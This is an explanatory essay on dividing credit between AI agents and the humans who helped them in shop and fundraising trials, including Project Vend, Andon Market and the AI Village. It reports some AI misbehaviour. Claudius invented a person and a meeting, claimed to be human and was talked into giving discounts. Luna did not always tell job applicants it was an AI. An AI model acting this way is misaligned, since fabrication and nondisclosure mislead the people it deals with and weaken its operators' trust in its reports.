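# Crediting results between AI agents and human helpers in shop and fundraising trials

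## Shops and fundraisers run by AI agents, and the people who helped

AI agents in a project called the AI Village raised about $2,000 for charity in spring 2025. In April 2026, newer and far more capable agents tried again and raised $510. AI Digest, a charity, runs the Village as a public experiment in which AI models from several companies, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work on goals that the organisers set.

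Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributed the drop in donations mainly to people. Viewers following the agents had been the main source of donations in 2025, and a year later they were less excited to watch. A fundraiser run by AI had also lost some of its novelty. AI Digest had closed the chat to humans, so they could no longer prod or help the agents. She thought the agents' own work had improved. They built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

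So the total fell while the agents got better, which makes it a poor measure of the agents alone. The same problem affects a few other trials since 2025, in which companies put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. People filled the shelves, approved purchases, answered questions, corrected mistakes and bought the goods. Nobody can say what the agents achieved without first working out what those people contributed.

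### Agents, operators and helpers

An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a price list. A language model on its own only takes in text and images and returns text. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes the loop that turns one into an agent. Software sends the model a prompt with its situation, its goal, its own notes and the latest events. The model responds by choosing a tool, such as a click at given screen coordinates. The server makes the click, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt, and the loop repeats for hours.

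A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after about 40 actions the Village software prompts each agent to write notes on what to remember and start afresh from them. Sometimes an agent doesn't note that it has a Twitter account, and after that it never tweets again.

A model's scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and procedures around it. People write most of it, and it can matter as much as the model. The Stockholm café's agent once ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an employee of the company behind the café who suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could see.

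The operator is the organisation that sets up the trial, maintains the agent and can step in. AI Digest operates the Village. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, operates the boutique and the café. It also ran the office vending machines with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A helper is any person whose action contributes to the result, including the operator's staff, hired workers, customers, viewers and donors. Customers count because someone might come in to see a shop with an AI manager and buy a can of soda, and we would learn little about the manager from that sale.

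### Real money in an arranged setting

These are semi-real field trials, meaning that they involve real money, goods or donors, but the organisers still supply, shield or restrict part of the setting. Andon Labs had started with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending business. The later office shop sold drinks and tungsten cubes to paying employees, and it lost real money on the cubes. The donations in the Village went to real charities.

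Much of the remaining human help was planned in advance. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's email tool could not send real email in the first phase of the office experiment. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent got a proper web browser but still had no way to pay, so it always had to check with a human before buying anything.

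The boutique, Andon Market, has an ordinary storefront and sells to strangers, but Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month. They also gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer. Fortune (2026) reported that the shop workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay whatever Luna does. In the Village, AI Digest sets up the agents' email accounts and pays for the computing. Binksmith says the computing costs around $10,000 a month for the whole Village, or roughly twenty times what the 2026 fundraiser raised.

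Free premises and a patient supplier make an agent's results look better, but a ban on making payments slows it down, and so do customers who treat the shop as a game. In *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs says that people at most of its sites tried to trick the agents several times a day, and acknowledges that this may reduce realism. The boutique's rent also hurt Luna's results. Observer cites an estimate by Luna of $6,000 to $8,000 in monthly revenue, against operating costs of about $14,300. The founders had committed to rent about equal to that revenue before Luna sold anything, so Luna is not responsible for all of the shop's losses.

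### The trials in outline

The last column of the table gives the as-run result, which includes all the human help. Anthropic reported the outcomes of the office shop, and AI Digest reported those of the fundraisers. The latest figures for the two street businesses come from the press. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate who visited the boutique, and Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) covers the café.

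| Trial | Dates | Models | Goal | What humans did | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Spring 2025, about a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Make a profit from an office shop | Restocked, acted as wholesaler, bought the goods | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Same, with sites in three cities | Checked purchases, delivered, stocked, stepped in | Loss-making weeks largely gone by December |
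| Andon Market, San Francisco | From April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run a street shop | Signed the lease, staffed the floor | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September 2026 |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | From April 2026 | Gemini at launch | Run a profitable café | Made and served the coffee | No profit by November 2026; under 10 purchases on most days |
| AI Village fundraiser, 2025 | April to May 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1; later o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Raise money for a charity of the agents' choice | Advised and distracted the agents in open chat, donated | $1,984 |
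| AI Village fundraiser, 2026 | April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 near the end | Raise money for Doctors Without Borders | Approved outreach, tested pages, donated | $510 from 17 donors |

Some entries are less certain than they look. Anthropic says the two phases of Project Vend were not cleanly separated, because the team kept changing the set-up. For the 2025 fundraiser, Tekofsky counts 30 days of about two hours each in *Season 1 Recap*, while AI Digest's page for the goal gives 38 days. The Village runs only on weekdays, so the longer count probably includes weekends. Both sources report $1,481 raised for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The number of donors in 2026 comes from AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, where a Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about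 possible errors. Tekofsky does confirm the $510.

The café's model may also have changed. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports that Andon Labs has since moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. But the article says the trial started in June instead of April, so its report of the switch needs confirmation from a better source.

### Three meanings of "who achieved this?"

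In August 2026 Luna dismissed a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder to look it up. The question of who fired the worker can be understood in at least three ways, and the answer depends on which is meant.

Finding out who performed each step takes a record of the events and a careful reading of it. Luna wrote the policy and made the dismissal, and the reminder came from outside.

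One can also ask about each contributor's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between the result with that contributor and the result if they had been absent or replaced. If Luna would have let the lateness continue without the reminder, then the reminder may account for the whole outcome, even though it was a tiny share of the work. We can't determine this from a log, because a log doesn't show what would have happened without the reminder.

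One can also ask who is answerable for the result. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the workers' legal employer, so it would face any claims for unpaid rent or wages. A language model cannot be sued for these, although a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, contains the line "If this store fails, it's my failure". Answerability depends on law and contract, and in these trials it nearly always falls on the operator, however well or badly the agent did. The discussion from here on covers who performed the steps and who made the difference, because those questions bear on an agent's abilities.

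The amount of work an agent does can easily be out of proportion to its effect on the result. By AI Digest's summary, the agents in the 2026 fundraiser built a 29-page campaign site, made two videos and two games, and wrote a poem for donors to unlock at $500. All this made only a modest difference, and donations still depended heavily on individual people happening to find the campaign. In the dismissal, by contrast, one short message may have decided the matter.

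Credit is also harder to divide when several contributors are all necessary. Suppose an office shop takes $100 in a day, and would have taken nothing if it had lacked either an agent to order stock or a person to fill the fridge. By that test, each contributed $100, although the shop took only $100 in total. If another person who can carry a crate replaced the restocker, the shop would still take $100, so the restocker's contribution, measured against a replacement, is zero.

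The agent's contribution also depends on what it is compared with. If the alternative was an empty fridge, the first office agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, sold things that nobody would otherwise have sold. But it did badly compared with a competent human shopkeeper, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius for the job. Both judgements can be true, so anyone who claims that the agent "made" some amount of money needs to say what they are comparing it with.

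Accounts differ even on who performed the steps. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) credits Luna with hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with vendors, and the attendants with greeting customers and restocking. The post in Luna's name lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand, but the SFGate reporter came away believing that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix, who works on the shop floor, told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". These accounts may describe different months or different kinds of decision, but it is hard to tell without the logs.

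### Why the answer matters

People cite these trials as evidence on whether AI can earn money and pursue long-term goals without human intervention. Anthropic gave that question as a reason for running the first trial. It argued that a model's economic value is limited by how long the model can work without someone stepping in, and that an AI that could improve itself and earn money with no human involved would be a new kind of actor in economic and political life. It also noted that criminals might use such agents to finance themselves, and that a more capable AI might have its own reasons to gather resources without humans knowing. All of these possibilities depend on the AI working without human intervention, but the result of a trial as run includes the effects of human help.

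Public accounts tend to lose that detail. Fortune reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the aim as zero human "decision-makers", which still allows for humans who carry out the work. Headlines make the human role less visible. Landymore's headline of 12 May 2026 described the agent as driving the Stockholm café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) about the same café, which was then in its first weeks of trading.

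Figures from that month could support either account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs, so it is weak evidence of how the café would do in an ordinary month. Many of the customers found it amusing to visit a café with an AI in charge, and they might not come back. Tuutti found that by November, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in on many days.

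Human help has to be considered when judging poor results as well as good ones. In August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. The company wrote that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its own team. Some of that intervention stopped bad deals, so the agents would probably have done worse alone.

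## Tracing one sale to see who did what

Working out who did what is easier for a single sale than for a month of trading. A sale has about a dozen steps, and for most of them the published accounts of Anthropic's office shop make clear who took the step. The shop's best-known product was the tungsten cube, a block of very dense metal. Lewis-Kraus noted in his New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that one the size of a die weighs about as much as a pipe wrench. TIME reported that the agent ordered around 40 cubes and sold most at a loss, and that Anthropic's staff ended up using them as paperweights.

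### The fridge and its instructions

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius's shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine whose task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius started with some money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The machine held about 10 products per slot and the stockroom about 30 of each product, and the prompt included a warning against ordering far more than that.

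The prompt also set an hourly fee for physical work by Andon Labs' staff, such as restocking or inspecting the machine, and let Claudius ask them questions for free. The excerpt Anthropic published has a placeholder where the fee should be.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Its emails never left the experiment, and Andon Labs secretly answered the ones to wholesalers. Anthropic concedes that aspects of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive". For example, Claudius's instructions described email, but it was talking to people over Slack.

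Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, told the podcast Latent Space that the company built the first version in about three days. They reused the code from their vending simulation and replaced the simulated parts. A second model did the physical jobs in the simulation, and Andon Labs' staff did them in the office, the founders explained in an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. They expected Claudius to choose new snacks based on which ones had sold. They hadn't designed the shop to take orders, but customers started placing them on Slack and Claudius accepted them.

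### From request to payment

None of these accounts follows a single cube from start to finish. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the project, describes the usual route of a special order, with Swedish candy as the example. The table combines that route with what Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus, TIME and the founders reported about the cubes and the shop's money.

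| Step | Who took it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a tungsten cube | Customer | An engineer asked for a one-inch cube |
| Agreeing to stock it | Agent | Its instructions allowed unusual products |
| Finding a supplier | Agent, probably | It usually did this by searching the web |
| Replying as the wholesaler | Operator | Claudius did not know |
| Quoting a price to the customer | Agent | It did no research beforehand |
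| Accepting the price | Customer | Sometimes after winning a discount |
| Deciding to order | Agent | Around 40 cubes |
| Reviewing the order | Unknown | Staff may have looked at it first |
| Paying the real supplier | Operator, probably | Claudius had no real bank account |
| Shipping the cubes | Unknown | Presumably the real supplier |
| Asking for help with the delivery | Agent | A message to Andon Labs |
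| Fetching the cubes and loading them | Operator | For the hourly fee |
| Telling the customer | Agent | On Slack |
| Collecting the cube and paying | Customer | By card or through the payment app Venmo |

Claudius has six of the fourteen rows, but that count depends on how we divide the work. If we split the fetching and loading into three rows, for picking up the parcel, carrying it to the office and unpacking it, Andon Labs would gain two rows for the same work. The table is more useful for finding the steps where somebody made a decision. Claudius chose to stock the cubes and set the quantity and price, and those choices largely determined whether the shop made money on them.

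The most important gap is what Andon Labs did as the wholesaler. Anthropic says only that the company served as one. Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs first, as a precaution, so the staff may have passed some of them on. If they relayed a real supplier's price, they were only passing messages along. But if they looked for a better or cheaper cube, they did part of Claudius's buying and deserve some of the credit for the purchase.

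Payment is a little clearer. Backlund said the agent's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' own database, which showed what customers had paid, so somebody with a real account must have paid for the cubes. He also said staff were involved whenever the agent wanted to make a big purchase. But he was speaking after the first phase had ended, and it isn't clear that anyone reviewed this order.

### Whose ideas they were

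Anthropic lists two changes of direction among the things Claudius did well, and both began with a customer. In one, the engineer light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, and others joined in because, as Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME, it was funny to order tungsten from an AI that controlled a refrigerator. Claudius then began to treat "specialty metal items" as a line of business. The people who set up the shop had already made room for such products by telling Claudius in its instructions that it need not stick to snacks and drinks.

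The other change, a move to pre-orders, began when an employee suggested that Claudius take orders for specialised items in advance instead of just responding to requests. Claudius then used Slack to announce a service called "Custom Concierge". Claudius deserves credit for recognising a good suggestion and acting on it quickly, but the employee, who was a customer, thought of the business model.

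Claudius ignored other suggestions that were at least as good. One customer pointed out that it was foolish to charge $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that offered the same drink free, but Claudius kept selling it. Another offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery and labour, about two-fifths of what the shop lost that month. So a record of the advice people gave Claudius would tell us little unless it also showed what Claudius did with that advice.

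Claudius was better at finding suppliers, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone helped it search. When an employee asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Its email tool couldn't reach either of them, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have dealt with a supplier. It also kept track of its stock and reordered when supplies ran low. It refused to sell methamphetamine and turned down a request for broadswords, saying medieval weapons were unsuitable for a vending machine.

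Claudius was much weaker at pricing. Anthropic found only one case in which it raised a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin.

### Where the money went

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, according to TIME. Much of the loss came from the cubes, which Claudius offered below cost without researching prices. Lewis-Kraus reports that cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth between $800 and $1,000 that morning, it lost roughly $140 to $170 that day, out of a little over $200 for the month.

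Customers started the craze for the cubes, but Claudius set the prices. It also ordered somewhat more cubes than it had room for, since its prompt put the storage limit at about 30 of any one product. Its tools may have made the pricing mistake easier, because Anthropic didn't ensure until phase two that the agent could always see what it had paid for its stock.

The shop also lost money on discounts. Employees often got them by arguing that it was unfair for a colleague to have a discount code when they didn't. According to the transcript of Anthropic's video, one employee posed as the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and got a code to pass on to followers. Somebody used it on an expensive purchase, and Claudius rewarded the supposed influencer with a free tungsten cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers too.

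When someone questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius said this was an excellent point. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay a Venmo account that it had made up. Anthropic does not say how much money was misdirected or who noticed the mistake. A customer whose payment failed might well have reported it, which would have been valuable free help.

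### Seven kinds of help

The cube's route and the shop's other troubles show seven kinds of help. One way to judge each is to ask whether a competent stranger who had never seen the shop could have supplied it just by doing what the agent asked. If the result would have been the same, the helper added labour, access or money, and the agent still made the business decision. If the help depended on the helper's own view of what to buy, what to charge or which customer to turn away, the helper supplied business judgement and deserves some of the credit.

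The stranger has to stick to the agent's requests, because otherwise the test would be too easy to pass. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that any adult could run a vending machine business, so a stranger free to use their own judgement could take over the shop.

| Kind of help | Example from the office shop | Could a competent stranger have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Fetching goods and loading the fridge | Yes, given clear instructions |
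| Approval | Agreeing to a large purchase | Only if the answer is always yes; refusing a bad deal takes judgement |
| Information | Answering questions about stock; suggesting pre-orders | Yes for facts, no for advice |
| Correction | Pointing out that a person or an account does not exist | Often, but spotting a bad price takes judgement |
| Demand and money | Buying cubes; supplying the opening balance | Yes for the money, not for unusual demand |
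| Legal standing | Holding the real accounts | Yes, if willing to take on the risk |
| Design of the set-up | Writing the prompt, choosing the tools and the site | No |

Physical labour is the simplest case. Backlund thought that Claudius could have found someone else to fill the fridge if Andon Labs had gone on strike. That seems plausible for the shop in general, but Claudius couldn't email anyone outside the experiment in the first phase, so it would probably have had to recruit a customer on Slack.

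Even someone loading a fridge can exercise judgement, for instance by throwing out stock the manager has forgotten. A small sign that this didn't happen much is that the fridge contained a mouldering bag of russet potatoes when Lewis-Kraus first visited in May 2025.

Information includes both facts and advice, which should be credited differently. If Claudius asks how many cans are left and a person counts them, Claudius still has to decide whether to order more. An employee who proposes pre-orders has made part of that decision for it. The prompt's price list did not separate facts from advice, since Claudius could ask any question for free, whether about a fact or a business plan.

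Corrections are easy to miss because a tidy account of events may leave them out. On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another firm for restocking. By the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic writes that Claudius "eventually realized" it was April Fools' Day, and that this seemed to give it a way out. Claudius then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and told customers that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to normal.

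But in Learning Library's transcript, one of the people involved says that somebody pointed out the date to Claudius. Petersson also recalled an uncomfortable customer asking whether it was all an April Fools' joke. So the idea that ended the episode probably came from a person, although Claudius came up with the rest of the excuse. By the stranger test this was a minor contribution, since anyone who knew the date could have made it. It may still have had a large effect, because by Petersson's account the episode had gone on for more than 36 hours and was getting worse.

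Demand is harder to replace. Backlund said foot traffic was one reason for choosing vending machines, since people walk past a well-placed machine however bad its manager is. Claudius also had the advantage of selling to employees of the company that made it, who were curious about it and could egg each other on in a Slack channel. A passing stranger might well have bought a Coke from the fridge, but probably wouldn't have bought a tungsten cube.

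Providing legal standing takes little business judgement, but the shop could not have traded without it. In the office shop, this meant people held the accounts that real money passed through. At Andon Market, it also means people employ the staff. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted by Fortune, that for now no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

Designing the set-up took the most judgement, and people did nearly all of it before the first sale. For example, the prompt stated how many of each product the stockroom could hold, which settled a little of the inventory planning in advance. Some of the design also worked against the agent. Petersson told Latent Space that the team had wanted an entrepreneur, which might stock an item if five other people also asked for it, but the model had been trained as an assistant, so it fetched whatever anyone requested. He said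 this about a year later and called the model Sonnet 3.5 instead of 3.7, so his memory of the details may be imperfect. But Anthropic gives the same explanation for the discounts.

### What the books leave out

Claudius paid for some of this help and got the rest free. If Andon Labs billed it as the prompt said, each hour spent loading the fridge reduced the shop's net worth, as wages would. Answering questions cost the shop nothing. Claudius never agreed to pay anyone to play the wholesaler, because it had no information that anyone was doing so, although Andon Labs could in principle have added a charge to the prices. A customer suggested pre-orders for free.

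Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop like this one sells drinks for $100 that cost it $60, and pays $20 for an hour of restocking. Its books show a gain of $20. If staff spent another two hours answering the agent's questions and dealing with suppliers, and their time was also worth $20 an hour, the shop lost $20 once that time is counted.

The operator decides which help to charge for, and the fee need not reflect how useful the help was. In the first phase, the fee covered physical labour. By August 2025, Andon Labs was describing a fee for help with ordering as well as physical tasks. An agent that needed a person to place its orders would look less profitable under the later rule, even if it ran the shop in the same way.

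Rent may also have been left out. The simulation that Andon Labs based the shop on charged a daily fee, two dollars according to the founders, for the machine's location. The published part of the office shop's prompt doesn't mention a charge for location, electricity or running the model. Andon Labs also spent those three days building the system, and its staff then had to keep it running.

The customers' pranks, in contrast, hurt the shop's results, and with more ordinary customers Claudius might have kept more of its money. That is a reason to be cautious about judging its skill as a manager from the loss, but the shop's net worth still overstates what it earned, because it leaves out the cost of people's free advice and unbilled time. If Claudius had paid for those at the going rate, it would have finished the month with less than the $800 or so on its books. The difference depends on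 how many hours people put in, which Anthropic's report does not give.

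## Deciding which human help counts as the agent's own management

Human managers also rely on other people's work. A shopkeeper who finds a painter, explains the job and pays the bill can fairly take credit for the painted shop. Likewise, an agent can take credit for a result that people helped produce, unless those people also did the managing.

The post *My pitch for the AI Village* counts recruiting humans as part of realistic competence, and there is a good case for doing so. Agents have no bodies, so if we subtracted everything people did, no agent could get credit for any physical result, however well it had organised the work. We would also overlook an ability that may matter a lot. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Petersson told TIME that AIs could create a lot of economic value but that physical labour would be the bottleneck. An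 agent that can hire and direct people has partly overcome that bottleneck.

The people around these trials are not much like the people a manager finds for herself. Andon Labs' staff are on call and know the agent's weaknesses. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) names one of them, Leah Stamm, as Luna's main human contact. An agent may look like a better manager than it is if someone like that speaks up when it has forgotten something important.

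### Luna's answer to the sceptics

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. About two weeks later, people on Hacker News were arguing about how much of the shop its AI agent, Luna, really ran, and somebody asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day about things such as prices, orders and schedules, most of them without human input. It said it asked "the Board", which seems to mean people at Andon Labs, when it ran into a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. That week, for example, it had immediately reported a broken checkout tool.

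This description is useful, but it doesn't record each decision. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and counting decisions gives pricing a candle the same weight as choosing a strategy. By Luna's account, some of the decisions it brought to the Board were strategic.

Luna also wrote that what mattered was whether it owned the outcomes, but that doesn't tell us who made the decisions.

An agent's description of its own work couldn't settle the matter, even if the agent were careful and honest. Luna has only the information its tools and memory supply. It can't report a conversation between two people in the shop unless someone tells it, and within months it had lost track of a handbook it had written itself. Claudius had described a conversation with someone who did not exist. Luna also misjudged its own prospects. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that in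 April Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly called unlikely.

The logs the sceptics wanted would be much better evidence, although they would have gaps too. People who work in the same building settle a lot by talking, and a log of Luna's messages would leave those conversations out.

### Four tests for delegation

Delegation is help that the agent asked for, specified and directed. Whether a competent stranger could have supplied the help shows how much judgement the helper contributed, and four more questions show how much judgement the agent did.

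Human help counts more as the agent's own management when the agent noticed the need for it. A manager who sees that the shop is short of staff on Saturdays has done more than one who agrees when a colleague points it out. In a trial of autonomy, who noticed the need usually deserves the most weight, because an agent that doesn't notice a problem will never ask anyone to help with it.

Credit depends partly on who specified the task. If a manager gives a painter a colour, a budget and a date, the painter only has to paint. A manager who just says "Make the front look nice" leaves the painter to design the shop front as well. Good managers often give experts vague instructions, so vagueness isn't always a fault, but the expert then deserves credit for the design.

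Credit also depends on who checked the work. If a wall is painted the wrong colour, for example, someone has to notice and decide whether to accept it. Agents have to check through cameras, photos and messages, which is harder than looking at the wall. If an agent asks a person to check, that still counts as delegation and so as the agent's own management. If a worker spots the mistake unasked, it doesn't.

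How much credit an agent deserves for getting help depends partly on whether the agent and the helper could each have refused the other. When a manager can choose another painter and the painter can turn down the job, they work together because the terms suit them both. If the operator supplies the only possible helper, the help is part of the set-up, and the agent deserves little credit for obtaining it. If the agent can't realistically turn down the helper's advice, the helper is supervising the agent.

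### Hiring, decorating and stocking the boutique

The table applies the four tests to the main kinds of human work at Andon Market. Some entries are inferences from press reports.

| Work | Who noticed the need? | Who specified it? | Who checked it? | Could Luna have replaced the helper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting the shop | Luna, probably | Luna | Luna, at a distance | Yes |
| Serving customers and stocking shelves | Luna and Andon Labs | Luna | Luna, in part | Yes, through Andon Labs |
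| Signing the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | No |
| Getting permits | Andon Labs, probably | Andon Labs, probably | Andon Labs and officials | No |
| Employing and paying staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | No |
| Dismissing a worker | Andon Labs | Luna, with steering | Andon Labs | No |

Hiring the painters is the clearest case of ordinary management. Luna looked for painters and contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The painters could have said no, and Luna could have called someone else, so Luna deserves about as much credit for the painted walls as a human shopkeeper would.

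Luna also did most of the hiring. It advertised on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. When one applicant remarked that they couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it had none. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, News Anyway reports. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, so some may not have known what they were agreeing to.

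It's less clear whether Luna or Andon Labs decided that the shop needed staff. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) includes hiring in the mission that Andon Labs gave Luna, while News Anyway describes the instructions as opening a store and making a profit. This makes little difference, since an agent that can't do physical work would almost certainly have seen that it needed staff.

Once the shop opened, Luna chose the goods and set the shifts, and it could ask workers for photos of the shop. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. The schedule changed only after a discussion with the team, which suggests that someone else noticed the shortage or at least helped Luna see it.

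Luna's staff did some of the scheduling credited to the agent. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises an earlier Andon Labs post reporting that Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, had between them approved all 26 requests for time off. Luna had also approved seven straight days of shifts, which may have broken California labour law. A manager who agrees to every request in effect lets the staff decide when they work.

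The lease fails all four tests, because the founders signed it themselves and Luna had no say. According to bzh.life, Andon Labs also obtained the permits, and Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* lists permits among the harder tasks Andon Labs helped with. Luna handled some of the simpler formalities, such as registering the shop for rubbish and recycling collection and arranging the installation of a security system.

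Andon Labs employs the workers, so its staff also handle personnel matters, such as sorting out a worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift. How much this should count against Luna depends on the job it is meant to do. In a chain of shops, head office signs the leases, employs the staff and runs the payroll, and nobody thinks less of a branch manager for it. An owner has to do these things or find someone who will. Luna's work looks much more like a branch manager's, although Andon Labs calls Luna "the world's first AI store owner", according to The Star.

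### The dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs announced the unpunctual worker's dismissal on 14 August 2026. The dismissal took place in July, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which relays TIME's reading of the shop's logs. Andon Labs wrote on Twitter that Luna was by then running Claude Opus 4.8, although Stan names the older Sonnet 4.6.

Luna wrote the shop's staff handbook, but a person noticed that the shop needed one. Somebody at Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for employees. It had none, and Luna immediately wrote a full set. Under these rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

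Once Luna had lost track of the handbook, it kept forgiving the worker's 17 late arrivals, some of which left the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts from Andon Labs' post that the worker also asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna could evidently see a single problem and give a clear order, but it didn't put the incidents together and conclude that something had to change.

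A staff member eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning, as its own policy called for. The staff member then told Luna that several offline conversations about the lateness had already taken place, added that something seemed to go wrong on each of the worker's shifts, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, which Petersson admitted to TIME was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

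People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised that this was best done through a conversation, which meant a human would have to do it.

Sources disagree about whether Luna had warned the worker before this. Stan, whose article draws on Business Insider's interview with the company, writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Business2Community and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* give similar accounts. But if Luna had already been following its handbook's steps, it would be odd for it to recommend a formal warning after rereading the handbook. Andon Labs' earlier post also counted 27 unexcused late arrivals under Luna and Mona, and no warnings from either agent.

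A likely source of the confusion is what the staff member told Luna. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna was told "previous warnings had been issued", and the logs quoted by TIME refer to offline conversations. Luna forgets things, so it might have needed reminding of its own warnings, but the word "offline" suggests that people talked face to face. Luna may have sent the worker some mild reminders, but most probably it never gave a formal warning, and the serious conversations about lateness were between humans. If so, people did more of the managing than even the story of the forgotten handbook suggests.

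### How much of the dismissal was Luna's

The human review at the end takes little credit away from Luna. Many companies have a personnel department check a dismissal before it goes ahead, and a manager who asks a colleague to break the news in person still made the decision.

The help that came before the recommendation matters much more. The staff member's first message mainly made up for Luna's bad memory, and Luna then made a reasonable decision of its own. With only that reminder, Luna would have issued a warning, and the worker would have kept the job, at least for a while. It is rare in these trials to be able to tell what the agent would have done with less help. The second message supplied new facts and strongly hinted at what to conclude from them, which led Luna to change the warning to a dismissal.

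That message also went beyond Andon Labs' stated rule for intervening. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Recommending a warning for lateness was neither, yet the staff member pressed Luna to reconsider.

Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading models and found that the most advanced ones agreed with Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is some evidence that dismissal was defensible. But if the replays included the leading question, they mostly show that the models will agree with a boss who has made his wishes clear. They don't show whether any of the models would have noticed 17 late arrivals without help.

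A later incident suggests that the lateness that led to the dismissal would probably have gone on for much longer if it had been left to Luna. News Anyway reports that, after the dismissal, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, which was by then running a newer model, Claude Fable 5, replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as "no issue".

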